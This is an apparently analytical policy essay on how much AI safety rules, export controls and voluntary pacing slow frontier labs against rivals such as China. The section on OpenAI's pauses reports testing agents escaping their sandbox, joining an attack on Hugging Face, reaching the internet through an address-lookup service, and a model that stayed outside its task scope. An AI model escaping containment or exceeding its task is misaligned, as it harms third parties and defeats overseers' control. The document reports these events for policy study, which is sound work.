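Restrictions on access offer another test of how far outsiders depend on the leaders. In late November 2026, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. If the gap does widen, it will be hard to tell how much each measure contributed, because both are happening at once.

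Models that a company withholds from the public could show how much Chinese laboratories' progress depends on learning from American models. Only selected partners received Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, so Chinese laboratories could not openly query it, and the time they took to match it might have shown how fast they advance without such help. But Anthropic was selling access to Fable 5, a model of similar ability, before Kimi K3.1 Pro caught up. A cleaner test would require every American company to withhold models of that ability for longer than Chinese laboratories now take to catch up, and the companies would lose months of sales.

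## What safety rules have cost in time

A safety rule can use up a developer's money and computing power, delay the release of a finished model, or stop research. Lost research slows the development of the next model. A delayed release can also slow it, for example if the safety tests use chips that would have trained that next model.

### What the American safety laws add to training costs

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, estimated in November 2025 what the American safety laws of the time would cost. These were California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a federal bill. They mainly ask the largest developers to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and tell the government if so.

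Alexander put the yearly budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that run similar tests, at $5 million and $15 million. He allowed OpenAI $25 million for the same work, compared with $25 billion to $75 billion to train a model such as GPT-6. The tests would then add at most 0.1% to the cost. People who work at AI laboratories told him that complexity, staff and delay would cost more than the tests themselves, and suggested 1%. He guessed that safety advocates' likely next requests, outside audits and chips that report their location, would add another 1%.

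If training costs 2% more, a tenfold advantage in computing power over China shrinks to about 9.8-fold. Alexander equates a tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years. If equal ratios of computing power correspond to equal amounts of time, the extra 2% shortens that lead by three to six days.

| Added to training costs | What remains of a tenfold advantage | Time lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.9-fold | 2 to 3 days |
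| 2% | 9.8-fold | 3 to 6 days |
| 10% | 9.1-fold | 15 to 30 days |
| 100% | 5-fold | About 4 to 7 months |

The last two rows matter because Alexander concedes that he could be wrong by a factor of ten, and that ten such rules might tip a close race. Ten rules that each added 10% would double the cost of training. By his own conversion of cost into time, that would use up most or all of the model lead that most researchers now measure.

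His method suits rules that a company can satisfy by spending more. It does not work for a test that takes three weeks however much the company spends, since even a cheap test causes the full delay. A cap on research compute fits the method even less well, because no amount of spending can restore the company's old speed and the delay grows for as long as the cap lasts. By the square-root rule, the 15% cap that Larsen and Dean propose would cut research speed to a little under half. After a year the company would be about six months behind where it would have been without the cap, although its training costs might not have risen.

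Alexander also doubts that the current laws slow the United States down relative to China. SB 53 makes large developers disclose how they protect unreleased models from theft, which could help keep Chinese spies out. He adds that a small rule now may prevent a much harsher one after a disaster. Suppose a law delays development by six days but halves the chance of a disaster that would lead to a six-month ban on training. The law saves time on average if the chance of disaster without it is above about 7%. The six-month ban is hypothetical, but governments have imposed much longer restrictions after disasters in other industries.

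### Products that arrived late in Europe

The European Union's AI Act provides only a short record of a real rule's effects. Its duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, with fines possible only from August 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in Europe and the United States on the same day, five days after the duties began.

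In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing parts of the EU's AI Act, mainly because the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply weren't ready. Companies that supply AI for uses such as hiring or credit scoring would get until December 2027 at the latest, instead of August 2026, and makers of AI built into regulated products would get until August 2028. Neither change would speed up the training of a frontier model, since the Act's duties for those models were already in force.

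The best-known delays in Europe come from older laws or from the Digital Markets Act, which regulates competition among large technology platforms.

| Product | Wait in the EU | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot, 2023 | About two months after it reached 180 other countries and territories | Questions from Ireland's data protection regulator |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones, 2024–25 | About five months after the United States | Uncertainty about the Digital Markets Act |
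| Meta's AI assistant, 2023–25 | About 18 months after the United States | Complex European regulation, chiefly over personal data |
| Meta's Llama models that interpret images, 2024 | Withheld | "Unpredictable" regulation |

In each case the company had already built the product, so the wait delayed access for Europeans without slowing the engineers' work, and rivals elsewhere faced the same American product on the same date. The stated reasons for the delays come from companies that were lobbying against the rules. A company can withhold a product partly to pressure a regulator, and outsiders can rarely tell how much of the delay the law required.

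One of these disputes did affect development. In June 2024 Meta postponed training its models on European users' public posts at the Irish regulator's request, and it did not begin until late May 2025. Meta kept training on other data, so it went without one source of data for about 11 months but did not lose 11 months of progress.

### Anthropic's 19 days off the market

On 12 June 2026, the US government placed Anthropic's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, under export controls. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order barred access by foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. Anthropic shut both models off for everyone because the order took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

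The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day, 19 days after the order. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) reports that the government had let the company restore part of its service in the week before. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the result as a fragile truce between the company and the administration.

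Competitors kept releasing models. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 in June, and Moonshot launched Kimi K3 about two weeks after Fable 5 came back. Neither company could have built its model in response to the order, because training takes much longer. But they could gain customers from the gap, since customers had reason to try another supplier and perhaps keep one in reserve afterwards.

The order stopped sales, but its stated terms did not stop Anthropic from training models. By 1 September the company was selling a better model, Fable 5.1. This is weak evidence that research continued at much the same pace, because nobody knows when Fable 5.1 would have appeared without the order. Lost revenue can also mean fewer chips later, though 19 days of sales is a small part of a year's total. The effect on research could have been far worse if a similar order had kept a laboratory's own foreign researchers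 away from its models.

Some of the lost time came from how the government imposed the rule. An order aimed at foreigners cut off Americans too, because Anthropic had no time to build a nationality check. A few weeks' notice might have avoided much of the loss, but it would have left the models available to the people the government was worried about. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* points out that the government has not published the order, so outsiders can't judge whether that risk justified the speed.

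### Europe's data protection law

Economists have had longer to study the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European privacy law that took effect in May 2018. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel (2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They estimate that the law caused about a third of the available apps to leave the store, and the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters.

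The fall in new apps is the more worrying result for innovation. Developers can't tell in advance which apps will succeed, so if half as many people try, some good apps will never appear. The study estimates that in the long run the law reduces both the use of apps and their value to consumers by about a third. It does not put a value on the privacy gained. It also relies heavily on comparing the same store before and after the law, so other changes in that period could explain part of the drop.

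*The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compared investment in young technology companies in the EU and the United States from July 2017 to September 2018. After GDPR took effect, the number of weekly deals in the EU fell by about 18% relative to the United States, and the average amount raised per deal fell by about 40%. These figures cover only the first few months, when investors may have been waiting to see how regulators would apply the law.

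Both studies are mostly about small companies, for which a lawyer or a new consent system is a large expense. A frontier laboratory that spends billions on a training run can afford both. The same rule would be harder on a start-up trying to join the frontier, so the GDPR is better evidence that rules reduce the number of competitors than that they slow the leaders. In the race models, fewer competitors meant a lower risk of disaster.

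### America's 1962 drug law

American drug law is closer to a licensing system for AI. Before 1962, a company could sell a new drug unless the Food and Drug Administration objected within a set period, normally 60 days. The 1962 amendments required companies to prove not only that a drug was safe but also that it worked, and to wait for explicit approval. Congress passed them after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe.

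*An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) estimated how the 1962 drug amendments affected the number of new drugs in the United States. Companies introduced an average of about 42 new chemical substances a year as drugs from 1951 to 1962, and about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate what would have happened without the amendments, Peltzman used data from the years before them to fit a model that predicted drug introductions from the size of the market. The model predicted roughly as many new drugs after 1962 as before, so he attributed the whole fall to the amendments.

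In *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) found that the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s. It also fell about threefold in Britain, which had looser rules for most of that time, so something other than American law was making new drugs harder to find in both countries. If the American figure would have fallen only as much as Britain's without the 1962 amendments to American drug law, the amendments roughly doubled the research cost of a new drug.

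Doubling the cost of development is still a large effect. Companies had to run long clinical trials before they could sell a drug, and some projects were no longer worth starting. Patients in Britain, the less regulated country, also got drugs sooner. Wardell (1973) compared the two markets from 1962 to 1971 and found nearly four times as many new drugs available only in Britain as only in the United States.

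Drug trials are slow partly because doctors must wait to see what happens to patients, whereas a laboratory can run thousands of tests on an AI model in a day. But a rule requiring proof that a model is safe could cause equally long delays if nobody knew how to prove it. The amendments also applied to foreign companies that wanted to sell in America, so they did not give those companies an advantage in the American market. An AI developer that wants military power or faster research does not need the bloc's customers, so it could avoid the bloc's rules by not selling there.

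### OpenAI's pauses

Accidents cause delays too. In July 2026, thousands of AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their sandbox, a digital environment meant to be closed off from the internet. Hundreds of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI discovered the attack on 20 July and soon afterwards stopped part of its training for two weeks.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the delays in unusual detail. The company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August, as were many other training and evaluation jobs involving Astra, a model then in development. The company wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It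 moved safety research to the new systems first. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this was the first public case of a frontier laboratory slowing a model specifically because of its cyberattack capabilities.

The slowdown kept GPT-6 Astra from the public only briefly. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that the model might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework. It released the model with stronger protections on 3 September, less than four weeks later, as OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes. Part of the research behind later models, however, had stopped for weeks.

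On 20 September, another agent reached the internet without permission during an information-search test, according to Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (2026). It sent questions to a public chatbot through a service that translates website names into numerical addresses. OpenAI stopped running its most capable models internally until it had closed the gap and tested the system again. It resumed on 1 October, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, so the second pause lasted at most 11 days.

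OpenAI also cancelled a release during the second pause. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* identifies the model as GPT-6.1 Astra, and The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that it had been due in October. OpenAI cancelled it because it did not stay within the scope of its tasks, according to Kobie's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (2026). The company released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so customers waited perhaps two to six weeks longer for an improved model. Part of the work on GPT-6.1 may have gone into its successor, and nobody outside OpenAI can say how much was wasted.

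The new monitoring also uses computing power. OpenAI estimates that the automated systems now watching the models need about 20% as much computing power as the activity they watch. If all of a laboratory's research needed such monitoring and its supply of chips were fixed, about 83% of the chips would be left for research. By the square-root rule, research would run about 9% slower, a loss of roughly a month each year. That is an upper limit, since much research needs no such monitoring, but it is much more than the few days that Alexander's 2% implies. No law required the monitoring, but a future safety rule might well require it, and then Alexander's pessimistic 10% would look closer to the truth than his 1%.

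### Whether a slower pace could cost nothing

Parrack argues that pacing may not slow the United States much overall, if at all, because a laboratory that goes more slowly suffers fewer setbacks. He estimates that OpenAI lost weeks to months to failed training runs, forced pauses and the cancelled release.

The two pauses add up to at most 25 days. A laboratory that loses 25 days to accidents over six months and otherwise works at full speed makes as much progress as one that works steadily at 86% of full speed. If pacing had prevented both pauses, it could therefore have slowed work by 14% without reducing total progress. The table shows the same calculation for larger losses and for pacing that prevents only half of the lost time.

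| Time lost to accidents in six months | Slowest pace that costs nothing if it prevents all of the loss | If it prevents half |
|---|---|---|
| 25 days (both pauses) | 86% of full speed | 93% |
| 55 days (both pauses and a month of wasted work) | 70% | 82% |
| 90 days | 51% | 67% |

On these figures, a mild slowdown could plausibly prevent as much lost time as it causes. To do the same, the cap proposed by Larsen and Dean would have to prevent about 94 days of lost time every six months, nearly four times the 25 days that OpenAI's two pauses lasted in total. The 25-day figure is a rough guide to the time lost. It overstates the loss because some research continued during both pauses, and understates it because the largest run stayed on hold for longer than two weeks.

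Whether a slower pace would have prevented the accidents is also unclear. The agent that escaped in September used a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions, and the same gap could have existed at a laboratory that trained fewer models. A slower pace would have helped if it had given engineers time to find the gap first. There is some evidence for this from the first pause, after which OpenAI announced security improvements on 18 August and an agent got around them about a month later. After the second pause, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, KSL reported on 23 October. A company that restarts before its repairs are complete may have to stop again.

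Some of the security work was also unavoidable. If a laboratory has to build stronger sandboxes anyway before it can safely train more capable models, an accident forces it to do so sooner and in a hurry. Pacing would spread out that work without removing it, so counting the whole pause as time saved exaggerates the benefit.

How quickly rivals catch up depends heavily on how they react to their own accidents. Suppose the bloc in the earlier example has an eight-month lead, works at three-quarters speed and has no accidents. If its rivals lose 25 days in every six months, they too average 86% of full speed, and they need about 71 months to catch up instead of 32. But OpenAI lost those days because it chose to stop. The escaped agents did not damage its ability to train models, and most of the harm fell on others. By October the company had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised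 activity by its agents. A rival outside the bloc that disregarded the harm to others could carry on training the same day.

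## How laboratories behave when rivals are not bound

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have each published a safety framework, a policy that lists which abilities would make a model dangerous and what protections the company will then put in place. All three now make some of those protections depend on what their competitors do.

### What the safety frameworks allow

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, adopted in April 2025, a model rated "High" for a dangerous ability needs safeguards before release, and one rated "Critical" also needs them during development. If another developer releases such a model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own for that type of danger. It must first confirm the facts rigorously and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than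 the rival's. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, barred the release of any model whose remaining risk the company rated above medium. Fortune (2025) reported that the new clause on rivals drew immediate criticism.

The clause relies on the idea of marginal risk, the harm a model adds to what other models already make possible. If someone planning an attack can already get help from a rival's unprotected model, weaker safeguards at OpenAI add little danger. This reasoning doesn't apply to AI systems that escape human control. A second escape can still do harm after the first, so each careless developer adds to the risk.

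Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) partly reflects this difference. When Google decides whether a model that criminals could misuse is safe enough to release, it considers what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. If equally capable models have few protections, Google treats the risk added by its own release as probably low. Its criteria for models that could automate AI research do not mention rivals' models in this way. But for both kinds of model, Google may accept security against theft that only matches the security of comparable models, so low standards across the industry could justify low standards at Google. The review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* finds that the policy still relies on the company's own judgment, with limited outside accountability.

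| Company | What it may do if a rival lacks similar safeguards | Limits on this |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Lower its own safeguards for that type of danger | Must confirm the facts, announce the change and stay more protective than the rival |
| Google | Treat its own release as adding little risk of misuse | Google's own assessment of the remaining risk |
| Anthropic | Continue without meeting the standard it recommends for the whole industry | Keeps the protections it has promised regardless of others |

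### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first framework, published in September 2023, went furthest. In a passage that PC Gamer quotes, the company wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models advanced faster than its safety procedures. This requirement applied whatever competitors did, with two exceptions. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its limits in an emergency caused by a reckless actor such as a rogue state, and a footnote added in 2024 let it lower its requirements if another developer crossed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards.

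Anthropic dropped that rule in February 2026. Its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates protections the company plans to adopt by itself from stricter ones it recommends for the whole industry but won't promise to follow alone. It attributes this to a collective action problem. If a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen", but gave up the promise because it expected to face such rivals later.

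In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) cited reasons besides competition, including how hard it had been to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low. Longer laboratory studies might have settled the matter, but more powerful models were available by the time they ended. No company could meet the strictest security standard alone, and the federal government showed little interest in imposing rules on everyone.

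Vague thresholds and unattainable security would have been problems for Anthropic even without competitors. But its old policy required it to stop if it could not meet its own standard, and stopping looked worse than changing the standard mainly because it had rivals. In a remark to TIME that Semafor quotes, one executive questioned whether unilateral commitments made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

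Anthropic still promises to delay what it calls highly capable models in two situations. Such models could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost, or help to double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument about theirs, it will at least match their precautions, and delay if necessary.

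The first promise lasts only as long as the lead, much like the leader's caution in Armstrong and colleagues' model. The second is conditional cooperation, as in a stag hunt. Neither applies to a close race with a careless rival, which is what a regulated bloc fears most. In that case, Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" pausing.

The threshold is also hard to reach. In July 2026 Anthropic specified that AI tools do not trigger it just by making research much faster than it would be without them, because overall progress must speed up too. In November METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). That finding alone would not necessarily bring either promise into force.

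Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call the revision the policy's most significant update yet. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders believed Anthropic had broken its word, and that some concluded no laboratory's safety commitments could be trusted. The new version does require Anthropic to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, explain where its protections fall short of its recommendations for the industry, and in some cases let outsiders review the report. These new duties take staff time, whereas the abandoned duty could have delayed development by months.

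In 2025 OpenAI expected to update its safety framework before any of its models reached Critical, the framework's highest danger level. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the document by August 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 version when the company rated Astra as Critical for hacking on 1 September, so the model reached that level before the revision was finished.

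### Hurried releases

Google opened its Bard chatbot to the public in March 2023, less than four months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Bloomberg reported the following month that a manager responsible for AI ethics had overruled a staff review that found Bard was not ready. The manager replied that senior leaders had decided together on a limited, experimental launch.

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, one day before Google's annual developer conference. Employees told The Washington Post that they had to squeeze the tests for catastrophic risks into one week to meet the launch date. OpenAI acknowledged that the launch was stressful but denied cutting corners. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to examine new models, compared with several months for GPT-4. People involved blamed competition, while the company credited more efficient,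 automated testing. Both explanations may be right, but one former tester recalled that some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing.

Release dates alone prove little, because frontier companies release models so often that many launches will fall close together by chance. Suppose, hypothetically, that a company has four rivals and each releases a notable model every two months. Even if no company reacts to another, a given release has a 37% chance of coming within a week after a rival's and a 60% chance of coming within two weeks.

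Release dates can be misleading evidence of how a laboratory responds to a rival. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, and OpenAI released o3-mini 11 days later, but OpenAI had already announced in December that o3-mini would arrive around the end of January. Altman's statement a week after R1 appeared that OpenAI would "pull up some releases" is better evidence of motive. It doesn't show that the company shortened any safety tests, since it could have brought the launches forward by cutting other work.

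Stronger proof would be a document showing that a company moved a planned date because of a rival and dropped tests as a result. The Bard and GPT-4o cases come closest, because staff described a conflict between testing and the launch. Their accounts show that some employees felt rushed, but not how much longer the tests would have lasted without competition, since companies also hurry to please investors and customers.

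### Laboratories that held back

Some laboratories have put themselves at a disadvantage while their rivals were free to continue. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023, the company explained that it had begun offering Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Anthropic had avoided advancing the public frontier, but OpenAI advanced it anyway with ChatGPT. The episode suggests that one company's restraint may last only until a competitor makes it pointless.

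In October 2026 Moonshot, which is outside every Western safety agreement, removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web reported that, by the company's own account, this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the possible improvement. Removing the material from training matters more for an open-weight model than for one behind a paid service, because the developer can't add safeguards to copies people have already downloaded. But users can also retrain an open model, and may be able to restore some of what Moonshot left out.

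Moonshot's motive is no easier to infer from the timing than OpenAI's. The release came a month after American agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation campaigns, when Moonshot had good reason to appear responsible. It may also have wanted to reassure business customers or its own government. Whatever the reason, a developer outside the bloc's rules can still take precautions that reduce its measured performance. The sacrifice was narrow, however, and Kimi K3.1 Pro still led the open-weight models on a general index in December. The case is therefore weak evidence of whether Moonshot would accept slower research.

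OpenAI paused training twice in 2026 after its agents escaped, without waiting for rivals to do the same. Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. According to The Straits Times, Amodei emphasized that no incident had prompted the decision and said the company had used the time to move staff to security and fix more than 18,000 flaws in its internal systems. Anthropic's share price was up about 8% on the morning of the announcement. This gives no support to the idea that investors always punish a delay, though one morning's trading can't show that they welcomed this one.

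### The calls for pacing

*Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' statement published in July 2026, had 1,171 signatures at one count and later nearly 1,400. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta AI. They warned that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. They did not call for an immediate slowdown, and the statement did not bind their employers. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added in a personal comment that laboratories should start designing such tools voluntarily, before the government got involved.

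Two months later Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further and argued that the slowdown should begin. His reasons were that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly through recursive self-improvement, and that OpenAI's escaped agents had shown what a badly behaved swarm could do. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. In his view, an extra year or two before models became critically capable could greatly reduce the danger, because today's models give researchers something realistic to study. He considers the models of 2023, when others first proposed a pause, too weak for this.

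Amodei proposed three steps:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and training methods.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law requires it.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

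Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone. The steps that would actually limit its speed depended on other companies or governments.

Martin, a former US Treasury official, writes in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed with Amodei within a day. Martin thinks the companies see their situation as a kind of prisoner's dilemma. Altman also announced that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's sale of shares to the public. That may have reduced the pressure from investors, but it did not limit research. In November, OpenAI also let four outside organisations begin assessments from within the company, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

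In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, said that the company, acting on its own, would wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. He recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days for the industry as a whole, so Anthropic's wait is about a sixth to a quarter as long. The difference is a rare published measure of how far a laboratory reduces its precautions when rivals aren't bound, although Amodei calls the 14 days an experiment and may lengthen them.

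The 14-day wait delays Anthropic's research by less than 14 days, because its researchers can keep using the previous model. Suppose, for illustration, that each new model makes research 20% faster. That wait would then set the company back a little over two days, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would set it back ten to 15. If each model doubled the speed of research, the 14-day wait would set it back seven days. The rule therefore slows Anthropic most when each new model speeds up research the most, which is when Amodei most wants development to slow.

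Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers Anthropic's offer to wait two weeks per generation hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of Claude follow once recursive self-improvement takes off. Even if all progress stopped during each wait, the six waits would add only 12 weeks. Häggström wants development to stop altogether, so a longer wait would not satisfy him either.

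### The race to the top

Amodei defends Anthropic's decision to build frontier models with the idea of a "race to the top". A company that adopts a responsible practice and succeeds commercially can attract staff and customers, and competitors copy the practice to win them back. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join. He reports that after a few recruits do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

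There is some evidence that laboratories follow a rival's voluntary safety measures. Anthropic says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted safety frameworks within months of its first one. California and New York later required large developers to publish such policies. OpenAI brought in embedded evaluators two months after Anthropic promised to do so. But the White House accord, signed between those two events, also called for outside auditors, so Anthropic's example may not have been decisive.

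The practices that have spread most easily are those that slow a laboratory very little, such as adopting a framework or hosting a visiting evaluator. A long pause could lose a laboratory the lead that attracts recruits. Competitors can also copy a weaker standard. OpenAI added its competitor clause ten months before Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, and the two companies ended up with similar reasoning about rivals.

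Amodei concedes that the strategy works better for a company in the lead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers this a bad bargain because Anthropic pushes its rivals to build superintelligence faster, while the safety practices it pushes them to adopt are "woefully inadequate". Amodei also says that a company can set an example from second place, which weakens the case for staying in front. Mowshowitz suspects that job candidates sometimes praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would give other employers a false idea of what recruits value.

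Whether the bargain is bad depends on how serious the remaining risks are. If good engineering and moderate caution can make AI safe, as Amodei believes, spreading better practices could justify some extra speed. But if nobody yet knows how to control much more capable systems, better practices do not make up for reaching those systems sooner.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), the political communication scholar David Karpf objects to companies setting the terms at all. He accepts that Amodei is sincere but notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's share sale. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors have influence because the government requires them and can impose heavy penalties. He also argues that evaluators who earn a fifth of what the company staff beside them earn will eventually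 apply for jobs at the company. He compares embedded evaluators instead to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose fraud at its client Enron.

The protocols OpenAI published in November cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which could reduce the problem of evaluators hoping for a job. But evaluators still lack authority, because a company that invites them in voluntarily can also ask them to leave. In his second essay, Amodei moves some way towards Karpf's position by calling for legislation that includes risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits.

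Karpf also argues that Amodei supports only regulation that gives Anthropic an advantage. This fits some of the proposals, since Anthropic already does much of what it wants the law to require of others. But Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and companies to remain liable for harm even when they comply with federal rules. These proposals fit Karpf's argument badly, because both would expose Anthropic to costs it cannot predict.

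### China as an argument against domestic rules

In a March 2025 submission to the US government, OpenAI warned that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030" and asked for relief from the many AI bills then before state legislatures. Google told the government that policy decisions would determine the outcome of a global competition. In May, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which supporters defended as necessary to beat China, but it did not become law.

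Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice" in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). He argues that it works only if the extra speed produces a lasting lead, safety rules slow innovation substantially, and the speed adds more to national security than the rules would have. He rejects all three assumptions.

Abiri cites a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese models, from 9% to 2% in 13 months, as evidence against a lasting lead. But Epoch AI, which measures the lead in months, shows that it has been short but has not disappeared. Rapid catching up is also a problem for Abiri's argument, because outsiders may soon build whatever the bloc restricts.

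Abiri's second objection, that clear rules can encourage investment, holds better for some rules than for others. He cites a review of environmental regulation that found generally small effects on competitiveness. The American disclosure laws fit this pattern, since Alexander estimates they would delay a developer by only days, but the number of new drugs fell sharply after America's 1962 drug law. Competition from China is therefore a much weaker argument against a reporting requirement than against requiring a licence to train models.

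Abiri's third objection is most persuasive when applied to rules that protect a country whatever its rivals do. For example, screening synthetic DNA orders makes it harder for terrorists to obtain a pathogen, even if a foreign laboratory has the better model. The objection is less persuasive when applied to limits on the pace of research. Abiri concludes that the only way to win the race is "not to play", but in the RAND model described earlier, a country that holds back while its rival races makes itself worse off. He explains why both sides would gain from restraint more clearly than why one side should go first.

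Fear of China supports other policies at least as well as it supports deregulation. Amodei uses it to argue for export controls, and both he and Mowshowitz think the United States has a big enough advantage to take reasonable precautions. If a company cites China when it opposes safety rules but not when it sells chips or access to its models, its main concern is probably the cost of the rules. Companies can also change their minds. Altman, whose company warned in 2025 of being overtaken, backed a slowdown 18 months later.

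### Antitrust law

Laboratories that want to slow down together may break the law by agreeing to do so. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A joint promise to train more slowly or postpone releases would deprive customers of better products, much as an agreement to limit output would. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support.

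Good intentions are not a sufficient defence for an agreement to limit competition. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on members competing on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was unreasonable. Laboratories that defended a joint slowdown by arguing that competition makes AI unsafe would face the same difficulty.

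Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a "ruse". Their suspicion has a precedent. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the large American carmakers of conspiring to delay equipment that reduced pollution, and the companies settled the case. They had cooperated on pollution so that they wouldn't have to compete to reduce it. An exemption for AI companies could likewise help them keep out newcomers or hold back a cheaper product, unless it covered only specified safety measures.

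Antitrust law does not prevent a company from slowing down by itself. Anthropic needed nobody's permission for its 14-day wait and could have chosen 90 days. Companies may also lobby together for a law that slows all of them, and obeying such a law is not a conspiracy. They run a legal risk when they agree on a pace among themselves. The legal status of public promises to slow down if rivals do is less clear, because a court might treat an exchange of such promises as evidence of an agreement.

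The Defense Production Act already allows some coordination. Under it, the president can sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and give participants a defence against antitrust claims. Officials used this power during the COVID-19 pandemic to coordinate the supply of medical equipment. The law requires federal supervision of the meetings, which would answer part of Hanley and Rao's objection. A pacing agreement on this model could cover all the American laboratories willing to sign, but the president could not use it to force a company to join.

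## Arms treaties that left a rival outside

An agreement among American laboratories would leave out foreign ones. Governments have accepted the same kind of gap before, in treaties that limited battleships, missiles and landmines while a capable rival remained free to build them.

### Battleships

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited capital ships, the battleships and battlecruisers that navies then thought would decide a war. It allowed Britain and the United States 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each (Foreign Office, 1924). No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, added limits on cruisers, destroyers and submarines, but France and Italy did not accept those limits.

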